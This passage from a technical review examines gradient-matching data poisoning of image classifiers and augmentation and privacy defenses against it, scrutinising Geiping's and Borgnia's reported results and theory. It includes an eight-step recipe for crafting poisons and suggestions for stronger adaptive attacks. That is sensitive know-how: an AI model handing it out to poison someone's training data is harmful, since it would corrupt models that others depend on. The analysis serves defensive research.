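With small enough steps, any angle under 90 degrees between the training gradient and $g_{\text{adv}}$ is enough to lower the adversarial loss. If the steps keep meeting this condition with some margin, and the cosine eventually stays above a fixed positive number, $g_{\text{adv}}$ shrinks to zero. The weights then settle where small changes barely affect the adversarial loss, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the loss there is low.

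The attack makes the demanding assumption that the angle stays under 90 degrees during the victim's training, even though the attacker optimized it at only one set of weights. Geiping and colleagues checked this by recording its cosine during a clean and a poisoned training run. The cosine was positive early in both runs. Later, it stayed positive on average in the poisoned run but turned negative in the clean one.

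### How the attacker makes the poisons

In the running example, an attacker who wants the airplane classified as a frog would proceed as follows.

1. Train a network on clean data, or download one, and keep its weights fixed from then on.
2. Choose 500 training images that already have the label "frog".
3. Give each one a random starting perturbation within the bound.
4. Shift, crop and possibly flip each perturbed image at random, as the victim's training will.
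5. Compute $\mathcal{B}$ on the results, and find how it changes with every pixel of every perturbation.
6. Move each pixel value in the direction that lowers $\mathcal{B}$, then cut back any change that exceeds the bound.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until there have been 250 rounds.
8. Go back to step 3 with new random perturbations. After eight such runs, keep the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

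The attacker never trains a victim network during this process and, after step 1, needs only the poisons, not the other 49,500 images. Eight runs of 250 rounds on 500 images process a million images, the same number as 20 epochs of CIFAR-10 training, although each image takes more computation because the attacker must differentiate a gradient. Geiping and colleagues calculate that MetaPoison, the earlier from-scratch attack, needs the equivalent of almost 9,000 epochs. They estimate that poisoning ImageNet for a ResNet-18 would take MetaPoison more than 500 days on one GPU, compared with less than four hours for gradient matching.

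Restarts (step 8) help because the result depends on the random starting point, and the attacker can use $\mathcal{B}$ to compare results with little computation. The attacker can also compute the objective on an ensemble of several separately trained networks, so that the poisons depend less on the peculiarities of any one network. Geiping and colleagues found that this gave a modest but stable improvement, though the attacker has to train each extra network.

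The random crops and flips in step 4 made a much larger difference. The attack succeeded every time when neither the attacker nor the victim used augmentation, but only 32.5 percent of the time when the victim alone used it. When the attacker also used it while making the poisons, the success rate rose back to 91.25 percent.

Geiping and colleagues also say that augmenting the poisons can replace an ensemble of eight networks, which reached 78.75 percent without augmented poisons. That comparison makes sense only if the victim of the eight-network attack also used augmentation, but their table lists that victim as not using it.

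Cutting the number of rounds from 250 to 50 reduced poison success to 40 percent. A larger budget made little difference for a single target, with success rates of 90 percent at a 1 percent budget, 95 percent at 4 percent and 90 percent at 6 percent. Splitting a 1 percent budget among several targets reduced success per target to 65 percent with two targets and 36.25 percent with four.

The success rate depends heavily on the perturbation bound. In the from-scratch test of the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, which keeps the 1 percent budget but halves the bound to 8/255, gradient matching succeeded on 45 of 100 targets against ResNet-18. The older feature-space attacks succeeded on none. Poisons made on ResNet-18 succeeded 36 percent of the time against MobileNet-V2 but only 8 percent against VGG11, whose design is quite different. Making the poisons on six networks, two of each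 architecture, raised the rate against VGG11 to 35 percent.

On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 80 percent of the time with 0.05 percent of the training images poisoned and a perturbation bound of 8/255. Geiping and colleagues also tested it on Google's Cloud AutoML, a black-box service that trains a model on uploaded images without revealing how. They used a single target and a much looser bound of 32/255. The adversarial label was the model's top prediction in one of five training runs and among its top five in all of them.

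The attack also still worked after many of its poisons were removed. In five ImageNet runs, the victim trained on a random half of the poisoned dataset, and all five attacks succeeded. With 70 percent of the images removed, three of the five succeeded. Random removal takes out clean images and poisons at the same rate, so the poisons' share of the data hardly changes. It also leaves the remaining perturbations intact, whereas mixing alters them.

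### The 2020 test of heavy augmentation

Borgnia and colleagues (2020) ran this attack against ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with a 1 percent budget and a 16/255 bound. They report averages over 20 runs, each with a new random target and adversarial label and a newly trained network. The undefended network already used random crops and flips, and the attack was designed to work despite these, so the results measure what the heavier methods add.

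Borgnia and colleagues compared the augmentations with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a training method from data privacy research. The victim shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length, then adds random noise, so that no small group of images can change the weights very much. Standard DP-SGD shortens each image's gradient separately. According to the extended 2021 version of the paper, they shortened only the combined gradient of each batch, because ResNet-18 doesn't work with the standard method. Their version therefore tests noisy training without DP-SGD's usual privacy guarantee.

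The table lists poison success for the basic and adaptive attacks, then clean accuracy and the difference from undefended training. All figures except the differences come from the 2020 paper.

| Training method | Basic attack (%) | Adaptive attack (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 90 | 90 | 92.08 | – |
| mixup, two images | 45 | 72 | 91.50 | −0.58 |
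| mixup, four images | 5 | 55 | 87.45 | −4.63 |
| CutMix | 75 | 60 | 91.62 | −0.46 |
| Cutout | 60 | 81.25 | 91.64 | −0.44 |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5 | 20 | 86.05 | −6.03 |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.01 | 77 | 86 | 91.33 | −0.75 |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.05 | 1 | 40 | 81.62 | −10.46 |

Two-image mixup halved the basic attack's success rate, while four-image mixup and MaxUp reduced it to nearly zero. CutMix helped least of the augmentations, although it had been the best mixing method against Convex Polytope poisons.

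One possible reason is that the victim didn't use CutMix on every batch, so it still trained on some intact poisons. Borgnia and colleagues write that they kept CutMix's random activation, but they don't report how often the victim skipped it or what the result would have been if the victim had always used it.

The two cutout rows separate the effect of erasing part of an image from the effect of choosing the worst case. Cutout alone reduced poison success from 90 to 60 percent. MaxUp, which erased squares in the same way but kept only the worst of four copies, reduced it to 5 percent. Most of the protection therefore came from choosing the worst copy. Almost all of the accuracy loss did too, since cutout alone lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

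The number of trials behind the reported success rates is unclear. The 2021 version gives more digits, with 72.73 percent for mixup against the adaptive attack and 5.26 percent for MaxUp against the basic one. Neither of these rates, nor cutout's 81.25 percent, is possible with 20 trials that each succeed or fail. The simplest fractions that fit are 8/11, 1/19 and 13/16, so some of these tests may have had fewer than 20 trials. The 1 percent for DP-SGD would need far more than 20.

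The undefended row's success rate and accuracy match, to the last digit, results that Geiping and colleagues had already published for the same settings. If Borgnia and colleagues reused those results, the undefended and defended networks faced different targets. The match could also be a coincidence, because clean accuracy hardly varies between sets of runs.

The choice of targets matters because some are much easier to attack than others. Fowl and Geiping, in *data poisoning*, the public software for these experiments, warn that there are "very easy and very hard examples" and say 10 to 20 cases are probably the absolute minimum. Even with 20 runs, each rate is uncertain by 10 points or more, so the table can distinguish a rate of 5 percent from one of 90 percent, but not, for example, 60 percent from 75 percent.

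It is also unclear which weights were used in mixup. Borgnia and colleagues say in the 2020 paper that they drew the weights at random, but in the 2021 version they say that they used equal weights to simplify the theory, and they report the same success rates. When four images are mixed, equal weights limit each image to a quarter of the mixture, while random weights give the most prominent image about 52 percent on average, so a poison will sometimes dominate. Reproducing the 5 percent result would require knowing which weights produced it.

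### When the attacker expects the augmentation

In the adaptive attack, the attacker makes the poisons on a network trained with the same augmentation that the victim will use.

This one change undid much of the protection. Between the basic and adaptive attacks, poison success rose from 45 to 72 percent against two-image mixup and from 60 to 81.25 percent against cutout, not far below the 90 percent without a defense. The rise was largest for four-image mixup, from 5 to 55 percent, and smallest for MaxUp, from 5 to 20 percent.

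DP-SGD changes the gradients rather than the images, so an attacker adapting to it adds noise to the poisons' gradients and shortens them while optimizing the perturbations. This raised poison success from 1 to 40 percent at the higher noise level and from 77 to 86 percent at the lower one.

CutMix is unusual because the adaptive attack did worse against it than the basic one, succeeding 60 percent of the time rather than 75. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix resists adaptation because the attacker can't know where the victim will paste the patch. But the attacker can't predict where cutout will erase its square either, and the adaptive attack did better than the basic one against cutout. Although the unknown location might keep adaptation from helping, it doesn't explain why adaptation would make the attack worse. With so few runs, the 15-point drop may be due to chance.

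An attacker who knows that the victim uses CutMix can still use the basic attack, so it is fairer to judge each defense by its result against the more successful of the two attacks. That result is 75 percent for CutMix, slightly worse than the 72 percent for two-image mixup. By this measure, Borgnia and colleagues' conclusion that CutMix beats mixup in the adaptive setting no longer holds, though a 3-point gap is far too small to show that mixup is better.

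A stronger adaptive attack than the one Borgnia and colleagues tested probably exists. They changed how the attacker trains the starting network, but they don't describe mixing the poisons while optimizing them. Geiping and colleagues applied crops and flips to the poisons during optimization, which raised poison success from 32.5 to 91.25 percent. An attacker could similarly average each poison with random clean images at every round, compute the gradient with the mixed label, and adjust the perturbation to work in the mixture. A stronger attack could therefore exceed the measured success rates of 55 percent against four-image mixup and 20 percent against MaxUp. In the 2021 version, Borgnia and colleagues test mixup with added noise against what they call an improved adaptive attack, but they don't say what they improved.

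Comparisons between defenses can also be unfair if they mix results from the basic and adaptive attacks. A table in the 2021 version lists attack success rates of 5 percent against four-image mixup, 95 percent against spectral signatures and 30 percent against activation clustering (both filtering defenses), 90 percent against a method that relabels images according to their nearest neighbors, and 86.25 percent against DP-SGD with noise of 0.01. The DP-SGD figure matches the adaptive result in the 2020 paper, but the mixup figure comes from the basic attack. Under the basic attack, the rates are 77 percent for DP-SGD and 5 percent for mixup. Under the adaptive attack, they are 86 and 55 percent. Mixup does better in both cases, but its lead under the adaptive attack is 31 points, compared with the 81-point gap in the table.

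### Is there an accuracy tradeoff?

The title of the 2020 paper describes protection "without an accuracy tradeoff", and two-image mixup, CutMix and cutout reduced clean accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 points, a loss many victims would accept. But against these defenses, the basic attack still succeeded 45 to 75 percent of the time, and the more successful attack 72 to 81 percent.

The two augmentations that cut the basic attack's success rate to 5 percent also lowered test accuracy, four-image mixup by 4.6 points and MaxUp by 6.0. An undefended network misclassifies about 790 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Four-image mixup raises that to about 1,260, and MaxUp raises it by roughly three quarters, to about 1,400. No method in the table kept accuracy above 88 percent while bringing the basic attack's success rate below 45 percent.

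Borgnia and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that four-image mixtures change the data so starkly that accuracy suffers. They call two-image mixup the best of the methods that don't reduce accuracy. They don't say the same of MaxUp's effect on accuracy, and they use MaxUp as an example right after saying that the augmentations "lose almost no validation accuracy".

Their later wording is more cautious. The abstract of the 2021 version describes the defenses as having "only a small accuracy trade-off", and the abstract of a later workshop version by Borgnia and colleagues contains no claim about loss of accuracy from augmentation.

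The evidence better supports the claim that augmentation sacrifices less accuracy than noisy training for the protection it gives. Against the adaptive attack, MaxUp beat the stronger DP-SGD setting on both measures, with 20 percent poison success instead of 40 and 4.4 points more accuracy. Two-image mixup also beat the weaker DP-SGD setting on both, though only slightly on accuracy. The comparison between four-image mixup and the stronger DP-SGD setting is less clear, because mixup gave 5.8 points more accuracy but 55 percent of adaptive attacks succeeded instead of 40.

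The accuracy loss from DP-SGD is uncertain. Geiping and colleagues found that pushing poison success below 15 percent lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, about twice the drop Borgnia and colleagues saw in reaching 1 percent.

The loss of accuracy may also depend on how long the victim trains. Mixup and CutMix were introduced to raise accuracy, so it is surprising that they lowered it in the gradient-matching tests, which trained each network for only 40 epochs. In separate backdoor experiments, Borgnia and colleagues trained the same type of network for 80 epochs, with a trigger patch on a tenth of one class. Accuracy was 94.3 percent without a defense, 94.4 percent with mixup and 95.1 percent with CutMix. Networks often need more time to fit heavily altered images, so the half-point losses could well disappear with longer training.

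It is harder to guess whether longer training would also recover the 5 or 6 points of accuracy lost to four-image mixup and MaxUp, because Borgnia and colleagues report neither method at 80 epochs. Longer training would also give the network more time to learn from the poisons, so a fair test would have to measure poison success again along with accuracy.

### The ImageNet result

CIFAR-10 has tiny images and only ten classes, so Borgnia and colleagues repeated part of the test on ImageNet. They ran 10 trials for each method, again with ResNet-18. The attack succeeded in nine trials against undefended networks, five against two-image mixup and three against four-image mixup.

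The order is the same as on CIFAR-10, and two-image mixup had about the same effect. Four-image mixup looks weaker, with an attack success rate of 30 percent instead of 5, although this difference could easily arise by chance in such small tests. Borgnia and colleagues don't report an adaptive result or clean accuracy for ImageNet, so it's unclear how much four-image mixup would lower accuracy there, or how much protection it would still give against an attacker who expected it.

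The attacker's budget in this experiment is also uncertain. The appendix gives it as "0.01% as in the original work", but the usual ImageNet budget in the original attack paper is 0.1 percent. Geiping and colleagues used 0.1 percent to compare network architectures, to test how poisons transfer between them and to attack Cloud AutoML. The slides from their conference talk chart poison success at budgets of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 percent. The appendix figure could therefore be correct, but a misprint for the usual 0.1 percent seems more likely.

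The two readings describe quite different attacks. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, so a budget of 0.01 percent is about 130 images, a tenth of one class, while 0.1 percent is about 1,280, or practically the whole class. If the larger figure is right, mixup halved the success of an attacker who had altered almost all the training images with the adversarial label. If the smaller one is right, the attacker still succeeded half the time against two-image mixup with a tenth as many poisons.

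## Why mixing images might weaken a poison

The tests of mixup, CutMix and MaxUp recorded only the label that the trained network gave the target, so they don't show why an attack failed. The proposed explanations are that mixing might weaken the poison, turn it into something the attacker didn't plan for, or make the network too smooth to treat one image differently from similar ones. Several of these could be true at once, but they have different implications for which augmentations should work best and how much an attacker should gain by preparing for the augmentation.

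### Dilution

Borgnia and colleagues began their 2021 paper with the hypothesis that a small set of altered images does the damage, and that mixing them with other, mostly unaltered images dilutes and deactivates them. With a budget of 1 percent, a mixture of $k$ randomly drawn images contains at least one poison with probability $1 - 0.99^k$. Equal weights divide each poison's perturbation by $k$. For a bound of 16/255 this gives:

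| Images per mixture | Mixtures containing a poison | Largest pixel change from one poison | Poisons' share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 16/255 | 1% |
| 2 | 1.99% | 8/255 | 1% |
| 4 | 3.94% | 4/255 | 1% |

Mixing more images together weakens each appearance of a poison but increases the number of appearances in the same proportion. In an epoch of 50,000 mixtures, 500 poisons appear about 1,000 times at half strength if the victim mixes pairs, or about 2,000 times at quarter strength if the victim mixes four images.

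To see whether this protects the victim, write $g(x, y)$ for the gradient that an image $x$ with label $y$ contributes to training. For a small perturbation $\Delta$,

$$g(x + \Delta,\, y) \approx g(x, y) + J(x, y)\,\Delta$$

The matrix $J$ gives the change in each weight's gradient for a change in each pixel, so it measures the attacker's leverage. Now let $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{y}$ be the pixels and label of a mixture before the attacker's perturbation. The perturbation adds $J(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})\,\Delta / k$ to that mixture's gradient. Each poison appears $k$ times as often as without mixing, so its total effect over an epoch is

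$$k \times \frac{1}{k}\, J(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})\,\Delta = J(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})\,\Delta$$

averaged over the mixtures it enters. The mixture width has cancelled out. If $J$ were the same for a mixture as for the original frog, diluted poisons would push the weights just as hard as undiluted ones.

Dilution alone is therefore not enough. $J$ may also change when the image and label change, or a perturbation's effect may fall faster than its strength. For example, if the effect grew with the square of the strength, a half-strength poison would have a quarter of the effect. Twice as many poisons would then do half the original damage, and mixing four images would reduce the damage to a quarter.

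Some evidence suggests that poisons do lose their effect this quickly. According to *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, a small perturbation can imitate the target's gradient only if the loss changes sharply somewhere close to the base image. The paper tested different subsets of 500 gradient-matching poisons and found that about 8 percent were responsible for the attack's success in from-scratch training. In transfer learning, where the poisons have far fewer gradient values to match, about 90 percent of Bullseye Polytope poisons mattered.

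Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) plotted these sharp regions in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*. They varied the perturbation of a training image along two random directions and measured how well the image's gradient matched that of the mislabeled target. Around some images, but not all, they found valleys where the gradients matched well. The network's output also varied a great deal around the poisons, and they concluded that even a slight change to a poison can alter its gradient enough to make it ineffective. Mixing that cuts a perturbation to a half or a quarter of its original size could easily move the image out of the valley.

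However, Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that small random noise alone does not stop these attacks, so not every slight change disarms a poison. Mixing changes an image far more than such noise does, so the two observations are compatible, but neither group measured the gradients of poisons inside mixtures.

Geiping and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded less often at a perturbation bound of 8/255 than at 16/255, while raising the poison budget above 1 percent made little difference. This suggests that the strength of each perturbation may matter more than the number of poisoned images. But the comparison isn't a clean test of dilution, because the attacker optimized new poisons for the smaller bound instead of weakening existing ones, and the attack already succeeded so often at 1 percent that a larger budget could help only a little.

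### A gradient the attacker didn't plan for

The attacker designs each poison as a whole frog with the label "frog". A victim who mixes images computes the gradient for a different picture with a different label. The usual classification loss is linear in the label, so for an equal mixture of a frog and a ship it splits in two:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\tilde{x},\, \tfrac{1}{2}\text{frog} + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{ship}\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}, \text{frog}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}, \text{ship})$$

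In effect, the victim trains on the same blended picture twice, once as a frog and once as a ship, and the attacker planned for neither. The training data contains as much of the attacker's pattern as before, but half of it now comes with the other image's label, usually from a different class. When four images are mixed at equal weights, only a quarter of the pattern keeps its own label.

More of the poison's pattern keeps its label if the victim draws the mixing weights at random, because the pattern is strongest in the mixtures where the poison's label counts most. The share is then two-thirds when images are mixed in pairs and 40 percent when they are mixed in groups of four. This is another reason the uncertainty about the weights in the 2020 tests matters.

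Mismatch has the best experimental support of the explanations. In Geiping and colleagues' crop-and-flip test, poison success fell sharply when only the victim augmented the images and recovered when the attacker did too. Crops and flips don't fade the pattern or divide the label, so dilution can't explain the drop. The recovery also shows that augmentation hadn't simply made the network immune.

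For mixing, the evidence comes from Borgnia and colleagues' adaptive attack, which succeeded far more often against four-image mixup than the basic attack did. The victim trained in the same way and diluted the poisons just as much in both cases, so only the poisons differed. Much of the original protection must therefore have come from a mismatch between the basic attack's poisons and the victim's training.

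This experiment doesn't show which part of the mismatch mattered. The attacker trained the starting network on mixtures but apparently still optimized unmixed poisons. The new poisons may have worked better because they suited the weights of a network trained on mixtures, rather than because they suited the blended images or labels. A direct test would measure the cosine similarity between the victim's gradient and the target's adversarial gradient throughout training with mixup, as Geiping and colleagues did for ordinary training. Borgnia and colleagues don't report this measurement.

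### Smoother class boundaries

Borgnia and colleagues (2020) write that poisoning attacks "gerrymander" the network's decision boundary around the target, so that the network gives the target the adversarial label while similar images keep the correct one. They expected mixup to remove the small, isolated regions this creates.

Suppose two training images of airplanes lie at 0 and 10 on a line through the space of possible images, and the network labels everything between 4 and 5 "frog". Ordinary training includes no images between the two airplanes, so it doesn't correct the mistake. When mixup combines them with a uniformly random weight, the result falls between 4 and 5 a tenth of the time. Since both images are labeled "airplane", the mixture is too, and training on it shrinks the frog region.

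If mixing worked mainly by keeping the network from isolating the target, it shouldn't matter much how the attacker makes the poisons. But under the adaptive attack, networks trained on four-image mixtures still gave the target the adversarial label in 55 percent of trials, so four-image mixing doesn't prevent a network from singling out one image.

The geometry is also less favorable to the defense than the example suggests, because the target isn't in the training set and a real photograph of an airplane is unlikely to lie on a line between two other photographs. Most mixtures look like double exposures. Training on them may make the network smoother near the target, but it doesn't directly correct the network's label for the target. Borgnia and colleagues give smoother boundaries as a reason for trying mixup but don't map the boundary around any target, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

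### Near-linear behavior between images

Mixup trains the network to change its output in proportion to how much of one image is blended into another. Borgnia and colleagues conjecture that this near-linear behavior makes it harder for an attacker to turn the target into an outlier.

*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that training on mixed pairs is equivalent to moving each image part of the way toward another random training image while keeping its original label. The equivalence holds because the loss on a mixed pair splits into one term for each label. When the mixing weights are uniformly random, the average move is a third of the distance.

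They then approximated the mixup loss as the ordinary loss plus three extra terms, which depend on how steeply the network's score $f$ changes with the pixels and how sharply it curves. For a network with two classes, the term that most clearly penalizes steepness is

$$\mathcal{R}_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} h''(f(x_i))\; \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\big(\nabla f(x_i) \cdot (r - x_i)\big)^2\Big]$$

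Here $n$ is the number of training images, $r$ is a randomly chosen one, and $\lambda$ is the weight left on $x_i$ after the move. The factor $h''$ comes from the loss and is positive for the logistic loss, the standard choice for two classes. The term is large when the score changes quickly toward other training images, so minimizing it favors a network whose score changes more slowly in those directions. With uniformly random mixing weights, the constant in front is $1/(12n)$.

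Zhang and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression, this approximate mixup loss is at least as large as an approximation of the loss under the worst small change to every training image. Lowering the mixup loss therefore limits how much damage such changes can do. They extended the result to some neural networks.

The size of the change the theorem covers depends on the angle between the model's weights and the image. With uniformly random mixing, that size is a third of the cosine of the angle, multiplied by a lower limit on the length of the training images. A perturbation that uses the whole 16/255 bound is about an eighth as long as a uniform mid-gray image. If the gray image were the shortest in the training set, the cosine would have to be at least about 0.38 for the theorem to cover the perturbation.

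The theorem is about attackers who make small changes to test images. Targeted poisoning leaves the test image alone, so applying the theory to poisons takes an extra step. The leverage matrix $J$ has two equivalent readings:

$$J = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta}\right) = \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}\right)$$

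$J$ describes how the weight gradient changes with the pixels, and also how the pixel gradient changes with the weights. If the loss stays flat around the training images even as the weights move, the pixel gradient stays near zero, $J$ is small, and a bounded perturbation can't change the weight gradient much. This link is plausible, but flatness at one setting of the weights isn't enough to make $J$ small. Zhang and colleagues checked their approximation only on small models and a toy dataset, where moving a third of the way to another example is a much milder change than blending two photographs.

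### MaxUp as a penalty on the pixel gradient

The theory behind MaxUp penalizes steepness more directly. Gong and colleagues considered copies of an image that differ only by small random noise $z_j$, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The loss on each copy is roughly

$$\mathcal{L}(x + z_j) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \cdot z_j$$

The last term is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages out when the victim trains on all the copies. When the victim trains only on the worst copy, it doesn't. Gong and colleagues proved that the expected loss for $m$ copies is then

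$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le m} \mathcal{L}(x + z_j)\Big] = \mathcal{L}(x) + c\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_2 + O(\sigma^2)$$

where $c$ grows in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{\log m}$. With four copies, $c$ is about $1.03\sigma$. The victim thus pays a price for every image near which the loss is steep.

This fits the large gap between ordinary cutout and MaxUp with cutout, and Borgnia and colleagues interpret the MaxUp result as support for the theory. But the proof covers only small noise that averages to zero, while cutout blacks out as much as a quarter of the picture, so the formula doesn't directly apply. Nobody in these studies measured the pixel gradients of the defended networks either.

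The adaptive attack provides better evidence. MaxUp and four-image mixup were equally effective against the basic attack, but MaxUp stopped many more of the adaptive attacks. This is what we would expect if MaxUp reduces the attacker's leverage, because knowing about it in advance should then help the attacker less. Assuming 20 independent trials for each method, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. Both methods reduced clean accuracy by several points, so a poorer fit to the training data could explain part of their protection. But it doesn't easily explain why they differed so much once the attacker adapted.

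MaxUp's success is a little surprising because it trains on the copy with the highest loss, and Liu and colleagues found that effective poisons have a high training loss. MaxUp may therefore favor copies in which cutout has missed the most important parts of the attacker's pattern. It still protects the model, which suggests that any such advantage for the attacker is small compared with MaxUp's other effects.

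### Four images, cut images and backdoor patches

Four-image mixup clearly beat two-image mixup against the basic attack on CIFAR-10. With 20 trials each, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 4 times in 1,000 if the two worked equally well. The result doesn't help much in choosing between explanations, because almost all of them predict that four-image mixup would do better. Mixing four images makes each perturbation weaker, leaves less of it with the right label, and trains the network farther from the original images.

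With random weights, CutMix leaves about as much of the attacker's perturbation as two-image mixup does. Mixup keeps half of the perturbation's strength on average at every pixel, while CutMix keeps roughly half of the pixels at full strength. Gradient matching succeeded more often against CutMix, which suggests that protection depends on more than the total amount of perturbation left.

That result makes sense if fading a poison reduces its effect more than proportionally. It also fits the mismatch explanation, because the early layers of these networks process small neighborhoods of pixels, and their output for an untouched part of the frog barely changes when a ship appears elsewhere. Both explanations are uncertain, though. With 20 trials each, a gap as large as the one between CutMix and mixup would appear by chance about 5% of the time, and the victim didn't use CutMix on every batch.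 CutMix was also at least as good as mixup against the feature-space attacks, so its weakness may be specific to gradient matching.

Patch-trigger backdoors show much more clearly that the form of the attacker's change matters. Borgnia and colleagues put a 4 × 4 patch on every training image of one class, then added the same patch to test images from another class. Without a defense, the network assigned 98.3 percent of those test images to the patched class. CutMix reduced this to 14.1 percent, but with mixup it was 99.8 percent.

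A gradient-matching perturbation covers the whole image, but the patch covers only 16 of 1,024 pixels, so CutMix can remove all of it. The network then trains on pieces of the class without the patch and has to learn what the objects look like. With CutMix, clean accuracy rose from 85.0 to 94.2 percent. Mixup only fades the patch, so the patch remains a reliable sign of the class in every mixture. When only a tenth of the class had patches, mixup reduced the attack's success rate from 45.6 to 23.9 percent, while CutMix reduced it to 7.0 percent.

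Mixup looks much stronger against backdoors in *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), where the attack's success rate with a simple patch fell to 0.27 percent. But a second network had already filtered out most of the patched images, so only a few remained when mixup was applied.

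## The differential-privacy argument for mixup with added noise

None of the explanations so far comes with a guarantee. In a 2021 paper, Borgnia and colleagues tried to provide one by adding random noise to mixed images and proving a theorem about the result using differential privacy, a mathematical standard for keeping individual records in a dataset private.

### Why a private model is hard to poison

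Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients' scans and publishes it. The training is differentially private if leaving out or replacing one patient's scan would barely change the probability of ending up with any particular model. Nobody can then learn much about that patient from the published model. Formally, let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness. For every set $U$ of possible results,

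$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in U] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon_{\text{dp}}}\, \Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in U] + \delta$$

The privacy loss is written $\varepsilon_{\text{dp}}$ to distinguish it from the perturbation bound $\varepsilon$. With a privacy loss of 0.1 and $\delta = 0$, changing one example can multiply the probability of any result by at most 1.105. A positive $\delta$ permits small exceptions to this limit, but the theorem for mixup holds with $\delta = 0$.

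Targeted poisoning works only if a few examples have a large effect on the model, which is what differential privacy limits. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this observation into a bound. They describe the attacker's aim by a cost $C$, which is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. If the attacker changes at most $P$ examples of $D$ to make a poisoned dataset $\tilde{D}$, and the cost is never negative, then for $\delta = 0$

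$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(\mathcal{M}(\tilde{D}))\big] \;\ge\; e^{-P\varepsilon_{\text{dp}}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[C(\mathcal{M}(D))\big]$$

The proof changes one example at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon_{\text{dp}}}$, so $P$ changes multiply it by at most $e^{P\varepsilon_{\text{dp}}}$. A second version covers costs that are never positive. Setting the cost to −1 when the target image gets the adversarial label and 0 otherwise gives a direct limit on poison success:

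$$\Pr[\text{adversarial label} \mid \tilde{D}] \;\le\; e^{P\varepsilon_{\text{dp}}}\; \Pr[\text{adversarial label} \mid D]$$

(Borgnia and colleagues reprint the second version with the wrong sign in the exponent, so readers should take it from Ma and colleagues.)

Suppose a network trained on clean data would call the airplane a frog 1 percent of the time, and the attacker has 500 poisons. With a privacy loss of 0.001, the multiplier is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, so the attack can succeed at most 1.65 percent of the time. With a privacy loss of 0.01, the multiplier is about 148, and the limit is above 100 percent. At the same privacy loss, the first bound, with a cost of 1 for every failed attack, limits success only to 99.3 percent. A useful guarantee against 500 poisons therefore requires a privacy loss of a few thousandths at most.

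The bound covers every attacker who changes at most $P$ examples, even if the attacker can also change labels. It still holds when the attacker knows the whole training set and adapts the attack to the defense.

### From InstaHide to DP-InstaHide

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) had already used mixup for privacy in *InstaHide*, a proposed way for hospitals and other organizations to train a shared model without revealing their images. Each participant averages a private image with several others, then flips the sign of each pixel value at random (the values are centered on zero beforehand). Huang and colleagues added the sign flips because averaging alone isn't secure. Two mixtures that share an image resemble each other more than two that don't, so an attacker can collect the mixtures that contain one image and average them to recover it.

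Carlini, Deng and colleagues broke the scheme the same year in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020). They canceled the sign flips by taking the absolute value of every pixel, then trained a network to recognize mixtures that share a private image, grouped the mixtures accordingly, and solved for the originals. Huang and colleagues had published a challenge of 5,000 scrambled mixtures made from 100 private images, and the attack recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 in under an hour. Mixing more images together made the attack work better, because a sum of many unrelated images behaves more like simple random noise, which averages out.

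DP-InstaHide keeps the mixing but replaces the sign flips with noise. The victim averages $k$ images with equal weights and adds a separate random number to every pixel value. These numbers come from a Laplace distribution, so the probability density of a noise pattern $\eta$ over $d$ pixel values is

$$\phi_\sigma(\eta) = \frac{1}{(2\sigma)^d}\, e^{-\|\eta\|_1/\sigma}$$

$\|\eta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $\eta$'s entries, and $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the noise. This distribution simplifies the proof because shifting an image by a total of $r$ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{r/\sigma}$. If the noisy mixtures are differentially private, so is any model that the victim trains on them alone.

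Borgnia and colleagues also give an intuition for why mixing should help. Averages of several images cluster near the middle of the range of possible images, so each should need less noise to become indistinguishable from its neighbors.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to $n$ training images, rescaled so that the total difference between any two is at most 1. For each mixture, the victim draws $k$ different images at random. After $T$ mixtures, the privacy loss is

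$$\varepsilon_{\text{dp}} = T\max\{A, B\} \;\le\; \frac{T}{k\sigma}$$

$$A = \log\Big(1 - \frac{k}{n} + \frac{k}{n}\,e^{1/(k\sigma)}\Big), \qquad B = -\log\Big(1 - \frac{k}{n} + \frac{k}{n}\,e^{-1/(k\sigma)}\Big)$$

The proof compares a dataset $D$ with $D'$, the same dataset without one image, $x_0$. Let $p(z)$ be the probability density of a noisy mixture $z$ under $D$, and $q(z)$ its density under $D'$.

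1. With probability $1 - k/n$, the victim doesn't draw $x_0$. The mixture then comes from the same images as in $D'$, so its density is $q(z)$.
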